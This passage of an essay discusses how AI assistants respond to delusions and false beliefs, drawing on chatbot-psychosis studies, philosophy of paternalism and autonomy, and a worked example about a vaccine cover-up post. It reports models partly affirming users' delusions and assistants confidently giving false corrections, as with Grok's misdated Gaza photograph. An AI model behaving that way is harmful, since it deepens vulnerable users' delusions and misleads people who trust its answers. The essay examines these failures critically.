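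Published cases do not show how common the problem is either, since journalists and doctors write about the most striking ones. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of the 800 million it reported that month, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But some people in any group that large will be psychotic or manic in a given week, whatever software they use. The estimate indicates roughly how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but does not measure how many it has harmed.

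When researchers test a chatbot with simulated users, they know exactly what the chatbot was told. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. On average, the models partly confirmed the delusion, and they suggested help or caution in only about 37 percent of the turns that called for it. They did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion. Because a scripted user says the same things whatever the chatbot answers, the test cannot show whether a better reply would have slowed a real person's decline.

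### Where argument is not enough

A delusion, in the psychiatric sense, is a belief that someone holds with great conviction despite clear evidence against it and that people around them do not share. Most conspiracy beliefs are not delusions, because many people share them and they usually concern the world at large. Someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landings is mistaken about history, but if a person has hardly slept for three nights and thinks NASA is sending them messages through the television, they may be ill, and correcting the facts will not help much.

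Clinicians usually advise against either arguing with a delusion or going along with it. Arguing tends to make the person feel attacked and alone, and agreeing strengthens the belief. They suggest asking how the person feels, taking their fear seriously without agreeing that the danger is real, and encouraging them to see a doctor soon, because early treatment works better. Someone who may harm themselves or others needs emergency help. In October 2025, OpenAI added a similar rule to its Model Spec, asking its models to acknowledge the feelings of users with delusions without affirming baseless beliefs.

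Reasoning with patients still has a place in treatment. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends at least 16 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for people with psychosis. The therapy includes re-examining the person's beliefs and how they arrived at them. The therapist does this slowly, knows the patient, and can notice when it is making things worse. An assistant has none of these advantages. In *Delusions by design?* (2025), Morrin and colleagues propose that people with a history of psychosis agree on instructions for their assistant while they are well. The instructions might describe the person's own early warning signs and say whom to contact.

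An assistant has to be careful about judging a user deluded, because true stories can sound delusional. During the Watergate scandal, Martha Mitchell, whose husband had been Nixon's attorney general, told reporters that people around the president were involved in illegal acts. Officials spread rumors that she was drinking and unstable. She was largely right, and psychologists now call it the "Martha Mitchell effect" when a clinician mistakes a patient's true account for a delusion. Sleeplessness, talk of a special mission, withdrawal from friends or a plan to act are better grounds for concern than the strangeness of the claim. An assistant can respond to those signs without deciding whether the story is true.

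### When the assistant is wrong

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, a Wired journalist asked several assistants why the United States had invaded. Claude and Gemini searched for the news and summarized it accurately. ChatGPT insisted that neither the invasion nor the capture had happened. Gemini had made a similar mistake when it told participants in a debunking trial that Charlie Kirk was alive.

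The capture of a president by a foreign army resembles many false rumours, so a model trained to resist false premises may reject a true one if it does not look up the news. Many users with no other source would accept a fluent, confident correction over what they had just heard. A model with no information about the past few months can reasonably say that it has not heard of an event and needs to check, but it has no grounds for denying that the event happened.

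Searching does not prevent every mistake. In August 2025, people on X asked Grok about a photograph of a starving girl in her mother's arms, and Grok said it showed a child in Yemen in 2018. It actually showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, and a photographer for the news agency AFP had taken it in Gaza a few days earlier. A French member of parliament who had posted the picture then faced accusations of spreading disinformation.

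When users challenged the answer, Grok at first replied that it relied on verified sources. It later acknowledged the error, but the next day it gave other users the same wrong answer. A correction made in one conversation usually doesn't carry over to the next, so unless the company fixes the mistake for everyone, each user has to correct the assistant separately.

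## Whether correction respects a person's autonomy

An assistant clearly lets a user down when its correction is false, as Grok's was about the photograph from Gaza. It is less clear whether a true correction can also wrong the user. Philosophers have mostly discussed this through cases involving parents, doctors and public health officials, and they disagree about whether even a good argument is always respectful.

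### Participant and objective attitudes

P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), contrasts two ways of regarding another person. Someone with a participant attitude relates to the other person as a fellow participant in a relationship, and so can resent them, forgive them or feel grateful to them. Someone with an objective attitude sees the other person as a case to understand, manage, treat or train. This attitude can be kind, but someone who holds it cannot argue in earnest and can "at most pretend to quarrel, or to reason, with him."

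Suppose a man tells his two sisters that NASA faked the moon landings. One sister asks him about the photographs, gets annoyed when he dodges her questions, and admits her mistake when he catches one. The other has read that arguing makes believers defensive, so she agrees with him for ten minutes, waits until he seems relaxed, and then mentions the rock samples. Both sisters tell him true things, but the second is managing his reactions instead of reasoning with him.

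Strawson thinks the objective attitude is appropriate towards people who cannot take part in ordinary adult relationships, such as young children and people with severe delusions. He thinks we should gradually stop taking it towards children as they grow up. He also thinks we can take it briefly towards anybody, out of curiosity, for relief from a difficult relationship, or to help us make policy. A health agency that wants to raise a city's vaccination rate has to think about the residents partly in this way, and so do researchers who measure belief scores.

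Strawson also separates two kinds of excuse. "He didn't know" removes some of the blame but leaves the relationship as it was. "He's only a child" suggests we should not hold him to the usual expectations at all. On the reasoner view, most people with false beliefs have the first kind of excuse, because they relied on bad information. The bias-and-contagion view can sound like the second kind, especially when its supporters compare beliefs to infections.

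But a belief can have psychological causes without putting the believer beyond the reach of argument. Strawson's lecture is mainly about determinism, roughly the idea that earlier causes fix everything people do. He argues that accepting it would not lead us to take an objective attitude towards everyone, because we don't take that attitude towards anyone on the grounds that their behaviour has causes. We take it towards a deluded person because the delusion prevents an ordinary relationship. In the same way, if loneliness contributed to someone's belief in the moon hoax, that does not show that they can't follow an explanation of the flag. To find out whether they can, we have to see how they respond to reasons, and in the AI trials many believers did respond, at least in part.

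Strawson's participant attitude consists largely of feelings, which an assistant may not have, but the contrast still applies to what an assistant does. It can reply to what the user said and revise its answer when the user makes a good point, or treat each message as information about which approach to try next.

### Epistemic autonomy and reliance on others

Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity and freedom to form beliefs by their own judgement. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argued in the 2006 paper *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* that nobody would have it if it meant accepting nothing on anyone else's word. A more useful definition includes judgements about whom to trust. Someone who looks up a surgeon's record, asks a few questions and takes the surgeon's advice uses their own judgement, even if they know nothing about surgery. They would have less autonomy if the hospital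 hid the record or rushed them into consenting.

On this definition, an assistant reduces people's autonomy if it hides facts they would want to weigh or makes it hard for them to stop and think. Telling them something they come to believe doesn't by itself reduce their autonomy. False beliefs can reduce autonomy too. In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) give the example of a man who walks to a closed shop because someone led him to think it was open. They suggest that his action may not be fully autonomous, because he misunderstood his situation. A correction would have helped him do what he wanted.

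Most people seem to think that reasons make influence more acceptable. *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* (2018) asked people to imagine someone persuading them not to vote for a mayor, with or without giving reasons. People found the influence less objectionable and less manipulative when it came with reasons. They also preferred an app that sent them reasons for eating healthily to one that flashed subliminal images of healthy food. The app comparison is less informative, because people may have objected to the secrecy of the images as much as to the lack of reasons.

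### The argument for epistemic paternalism

Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how someone inquires or what they learn, without asking them, to improve their beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in a 1991 article, *Epistemic Paternalism*, with an example from the courts. American judges often stop jurors from hearing about a defendant's earlier crimes. A perfect reasoner would want to know about these crimes, since they may be relevant, but real jurors might give them too much weight. Goldman argues that such interference is sometimes justified because jurors may reach more accurate verdicts if they hear less. The article also gives the example of schools that leave creationism out of science lessons.

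Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij went further in the 2013 book *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence*, arguing that it is sometimes justified to restrict how people reason in order to improve their beliefs. People are biased, but most think they are less biased than others, so those who most need help will turn it down. For example, simple statistical formulas often predict outcomes better than experts do, yet experts tend to overrule them. An institution could improve its staff's predictions by requiring them to follow the formula, though this would restrict how they reason. Ahlstrom-Vij sets two conditions for such interference. It must be very likely to improve some people's beliefs without making anyone's worse, and moral and other practical reasons must not count against it.

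An obvious objection is that the people who interfere have biases too. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the same kinds of constraint should apply to them. That reply works well for a formula, because anyone can compare its predictions with what happened, but it is less reassuring when a company or government decides which opinions people may hear. In *Fighting falsity*, Aird (2025) discusses censorship and deplatforming as forms of epistemic paternalism and accepts that they might reduce misinformation. But only powerful institutions could carry them out, and Aird concludes that nobody can use them safely.

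Another objection is that people are entitled to make up their own minds, even if they do it badly. Courts withhold some evidence that jurors might misjudge, but defenders of this practice can point out that safeguards make it less insulting to jurors. The rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides know what the judge has excluded, and a higher court can review the decision. If an assistant left out a fact because users might misunderstand it, they wouldn't know it had done so.

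Suppose a user asks whether a vaccine has ever turned out to be dangerous. In 1999 an American manufacturer withdrew a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, after doctors linked it to a rare bowel obstruction in infants. An assistant might leave this out for fear of encouraging conspiracy theories. If 80 of 100 users would draw the wrong conclusion from the story and 20 would learn something from it, leaving it out would fail Ahlstrom-Vij's first condition, because those 20 would be worse off. Telling the whole story would be better for everyone, because it includes the fact that a public reporting system picked up the problem within about a year of the vaccine's approval.

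Some philosophers think a little dishonesty is acceptable when a claim is well established. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) discusses Stephen John's argument that a climate scientist may be justified in giving a policymaker an overly precise estimate if an honest one would seem too complicated to act on. McKenna replies that this argument depends on the extreme dangers of climate change and would not justify dishonesty about most other subjects. Dishonesty could also backfire, because people who reject scientific claims often suspect scientists of hiding things. A user who learned about the rotavirus vaccine elsewhere would have a good reason to trust the assistant less.

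An uninvited correction interferes much less than any of these. It takes the conversation in a direction the user did not choose, but it gives them more evidence, and they remain free to reject the correction.

### Can a good argument be paternalistic?

Many philosophers have contrasted paternalism with giving reasons. In Seana Shiffrin's example, a man asks an acquaintance to help him build some shelves, and the acquaintance thinks he needs the practice. If she refuses without explanation, she substitutes her judgement for his, but if she tells him why, she respects his ability to reason.

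The philosopher George Tsai argued in 2014 that giving reasons can be paternalistic too. McKenna describes one of Tsai's cases, in which Claire is choosing between law school and graduate study in philosophy, and her father, Peter, bombards her with arguments for law school. The arguments may be good, and Claire may be rational to accept them. But she loses the chance to think the choice through for herself first, and she cannot easily separate the strength of the arguments from the pressure of hearing them from her father. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, quotes Tsai's three conditions. Giving someone reasons is paternalistic if the speaker:

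- acts from concern for the person and distrust of their judgement;
- conveys that the person is not capable enough of finding or weighing the reasons; and
- takes away an opportunity for them to engage with the reasons independently.

Several philosophers have replied that the fault lies in how Peter argues. Bondy says in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* (2024) that Tsai's main case falls short of ideal rational persuasion. Galley says in *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026) that Tsai's examples depend on features unrelated to giving reasons. Peter could have made the same points once, after asking Claire whether she wanted to hear them. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that reasons can be disrespectful, but holds that the wrong is acting against the other person's will. On that account, the main question is whether Claire wanted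 her father's advice.

Tsai's practical point still holds after these replies, since real arguments always come from someone, at a particular time and in a particular tone. But the replies do show that the remedy is to argue better, and that keeping quiet may be no more respectful. Galley imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation. In a diner he meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David has the relevant evidence ready, but decides she is too irrational to follow it and says nothing. Galley argues that David's silence is paternalistic because he has dismissed her as someone to manage. Galley thinks David should assume that she has made a mistake, as reasonable people do, and that she could understand the evidence.

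Galley and Tsai therefore object to the same attitude, distrust of another person's judgement, which can lead someone to lecture or to keep quiet. AI assistants may have no attitudes of their own, but the objection can still apply to their developers' reasons for the rules they write. A rule against discussing vaccines with sceptics would be insulting if it came from the belief that sceptics can't think, but not if it came from evidence that the model gets the subject wrong.

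Silence can also leave people in danger. A parent who asks how much honey to give a six-month-old with a cough has not asked whether honey is safe. Honey can cause botulism, a rare but serious illness, in babies under one, so an assistant that only suggested an amount would be helping the parent do something they would never want to do. Hardly anyone would resent this correction. OpenAI's early advice to reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs would make no sense here.

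Tsai's argument is strongest when the decision belongs to the listener. Claire has authority over her own career, and she may know things about what she wants that her father's arguments couldn't include. Nobody has that sort of authority over whether astronauts landed on the moon. A user may still want to work through the evidence alone, as a pupil may want to solve a puzzle without hints, and an assistant should respect that if the user says so. But telling a user about the telescopic pole doesn't take a decision away from them.

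Knowing more than someone does not insult them either. Fleisje points out that doctors usually know more medicine than their patients, who go to them for that reason. In Fleisje's view, doctors become paternalistic when they override what a patient wants. In one encounter recorded at a Norwegian hospital, a patient dreaded a needle in the spine and asked for a general anaesthetic. The doctor was sympathetic but kept arguing for the spinal injection until the patient hesitantly agreed. Fleisje calls this persuading rather than convincing, because the patient gave in while apparently still preferring the general anaesthetic.

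A user who types "OK, you're right" during an argument about facts may have changed their mind or may just want the argument to end. An assistant that accepted "I still don't agree" as an answer would give people less reason to pretend to agree.

### Nudges as reasons

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options. For example, an employer might enrol new staff in a pension scheme automatically but let them leave. Critics say that nudges bypass people's reasoning, but Levy treats many of them as implicit recommendations, like the order of names on a ballot paper. McKenna applies this to the pension scheme. If the employees have grounds to think their employer isn't trying to cheat them, the recommendation gives them some reason to think the scheme is worth joining, even if they never consciously reason this way.

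McKenna accepts this for pensions but doubts that it covers every nudge. A picture of a fly inside a urinal, for example, gives men something to aim at, which reduces splashing without giving anyone a reason to care about splashing. McKenna also objects more generally that it may be wrong to use a nudge even if it is rational to respond to it. Claire might be rational to accept her father's arguments, but that doesn't excuse the way he presses them on her.

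An assistant cannot avoid nudging people, because some point in its answer has to come first. Suppose a user asks whether a vaccine is safe, and the answer begins with the largest trial. The user will probably assume that the trial is the best evidence. If it is, the order gives them accurate information. Suppose instead that the company running the assistant has found that more people accept the vaccine when the answer begins with a story about a sick child. Users may still assume that the most important point comes first, but the company chose the order because it persuades them. Levy's defence covers the first answer but not the second. One test is whether the nudge would still work if the company told users why it had arranged the answer that way.

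It is harder to judge whether appealing to people's values respects their autonomy. Dan Kahan, who studies how values affect people's views of science, has suggested presenting climate change in ways that fit the audience's politics, for example as an opportunity for businesses to develop new technology. McKenna thinks people persuaded this way can be responding rationally, because the framing removes an obstacle that kept them from considering the evidence. An assistant could use this framing honestly if the opportunity is real. But appeals to values added no clear benefit when an AI discussed election fraud with Republicans, so an assistant may gain little from them.

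### How an assistant differs from a human adviser

People can usually guess what a human adviser wants. Claire knows that her father hopes she will become a lawyer, so she can allow for that when he gives her advice. Someone using an AI assistant may not know whether the assistant has been told to change their mind. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (2024) distinguishes persuading from informing by the communicator's intentions, particularly whether they want to move people in one direction. A list of true facts can therefore be an attempt to persuade even if it looks like neutral information, and the listener may not know the speaker's aim, as with cognitive infiltration.

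Telling users that an AI is trying to change their minds would probably do little to make it less persuasive, since warning participants in advance made no clear difference in the AI trials. Disclosure still matters because it lets users decide whether to take part in the argument and how carefully to check the AI's claims.

An assistant is also more fluent than nearly all of its users and can answer an objection within seconds, so a user who runs out of replies has not necessarily heard a good argument. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, warn that some people may simply defer to a machine's authority, in which case experiments would measure deference as well as the quality of the evidence. Others resist, as one participant did in transcripts from the 2024 experiments, complaining that the AI "takes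 anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". That is a fair challenge to an AI that relies on official sources, and the AI should respond by explaining why those sources are reliable.

Galley thinks persuasion goes wrong when it takes on an "authoritative air", for example when a speaker gives reasons but leaves the listener no chance to argue back. An assistant can avoid this by keeping its answer short and saying which part is least certain.

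In some ways users are freer with an assistant than with a person. McKenna describes a patient, Craig, whose doctor presses him to use a particular device. The doctor also controls which treatments Craig can get, so annoying the doctor is risky. A user can tell an assistant to drop the subject, or close the window, without hurting anyone's feelings. Some participants in the debunking trials did leave. But this freedom only protects people who feel able to use it, and someone who talks to an assistant for hours every day may find it much harder to leave.

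An AI assistant's mistakes are more serious because it has so many users. If 1,000 doctors each hold a few false opinions, a patient can often discover one doctor's error by seeing another. If one assistant discusses vaccines in ten million conversations and gives a wrong correction in 1 percent of them, it misleads people 100,000 times. Many of those people could receive the same wrong correction, and so might their friends if they check with the same assistant.

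An assistant can also show different people different arguments. Mitchell argues elsewhere that this can mislead people even if every argument is sound, because they do not see what the speaker tells others. Mitchell and Douglas discuss a politician who promises jobs to conservative workers but mentions support for gay rights only to gay voters. The AI systems in the successful trials also tailored their arguments, but mostly to the reasons participants had given. It would be more worrying if an assistant guessed people's politics and left out whatever they might dislike.

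### When other people are at risk

Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good, so objections to it are much weaker when a belief endangers other people. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict people's actions to prevent harm to others but not merely for their own good. Babies usually get their first measles vaccine at about the age of one, and until then they depend partly on the immunity of people around them. A parent who refuses the vaccine for their child therefore puts other people's babies at risk as well as their own child.

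False beliefs can also lead to violence. In December 2016 a man fired a rifle inside a Washington pizzeria because he believed an online story that people were holding children captive there. If he had asked an assistant for the building's floor plan and explained why, it should have refused, told him there was no evidence for the story, and urged him to leave any rescue to the police. It could have refused and referred him to the police without settling whether the story was true, since an armed stranger would have endangered any children inside.

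The risk to others gives an assistant good reason to raise the subject uninvited and to refuse to help, but a weaker reason to deceive the user or hide its aim. Mill's principle is about stopping harmful actions, and a refusal often does that without manipulating the user's beliefs. Deception could also increase the danger, because a user who discovers it may stop listening to warnings. A lie might save a life in some emergencies, but a rule that let assistants lie whenever a belief seemed dangerous would also let them lie when they were wrong about the danger.

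Public corrections can also harm bystanders. Aird argues that a debate with someone who denies climate change can go badly enough that bystanders lose knowledge they had. If an assistant answers a popular vaccine rumour clumsily in a public thread, people who had never doubted the vaccine may start to. This risk is a reason to prepare better answers or reply in private, but a weaker reason to stay silent when thousands of people have already seen the rumour.

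### A post about a vaccine cover-up

Suppose a user named Martin tells an assistant that the US government is covering up deaths from a new flu vaccine. He says the government's own database contains thousands of reports of people who died after the injection, and he asks for help writing a post to warn others. The table applies four tests to the usual form of each reply.

| Reply | Is the aim open? | Can Martin check the claims? | Could the assistant's answer change? | Did Martin invite it? |
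|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing and writing the post | No, if it hides the contrary evidence | Only if the post gives sources | It has not weighed the claim at all | Yes |
| Declining | Yes, if it says why | There is little to check | No, if the subject is forbidden | No |
| Flat correction | Yes | Not easily, without a source | Martin has no way to tell | No |
| Evidence with sources | Yes, if it says that it disagrees | Yes | Yes, if it says what would change it | Not directly |
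| Questioning | Often not | It makes no claims | Yes, if it uses his answers | Not directly |

The only reply Martin clearly asked for was agreement, so whether a person invited a response can't be the most important test. His post's readers haven't invited anything, and some might skip a vaccine that would protect them. An assistant can write the best case for a theory when someone wants to study it, but Martin's readers would take his post as a sincere warning.

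Declining can be respectful if the assistant gives its reason, because Martin can then dispute the reason or write the post himself. If the assistant refuses without giving a reason, he learns only that the subject is forbidden, which someone who already suspects a cover-up will find suspicious. If the assistant flatly corrects him, it is at least honest about the disagreement, but he has to choose between the assistant's word and the database.

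Questions would help the assistant find out what he has seen, but if it already disagrees with him, it should say so first. Questions alone would leave him without the facts he needs, and they can weaken true beliefs as easily as false ones.

Presenting evidence with sources does best on the first three tests. The assistant could explain that the database is public, which would be unusual in a cover-up, and that it accepts reports from anyone. A report shows that a death followed a vaccination, not that the vaccine caused it. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year, so roughly 1,700 of any ten million people with average health will die in a given week. Thousands of reports could therefore follow even a harmless vaccine if enough people received it. Martin can check each of these points, including the arithmetic.

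The assistant should also say what evidence would support his view. A higher death rate among vaccinated people than among similar unvaccinated people would be a serious warning. He is right that the database is a sensible place to look for problems, since the same reporting system helped reveal the danger of a rotavirus vaccine. Governments have also secretly misused vaccination, as when the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan in 2011 while looking for Osama bin Laden. This is not evidence about the flu vaccine, but the assistant would be wrong to call all such suspicions ridiculous.

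The invitation test affects how much of this the assistant should say. Martin asked for a post, so the assistant should briefly tell him that it won't write this one, and why. It could then ask what else he has seen and offer to help him write a different post asking the government to publish death rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people. If he says he doesn't want to discuss it, the assistant should stop arguing, though it need not write the original post. If he comes back with a good comparison of death rates, the assistant should read it and be prepared to tell him he was right.
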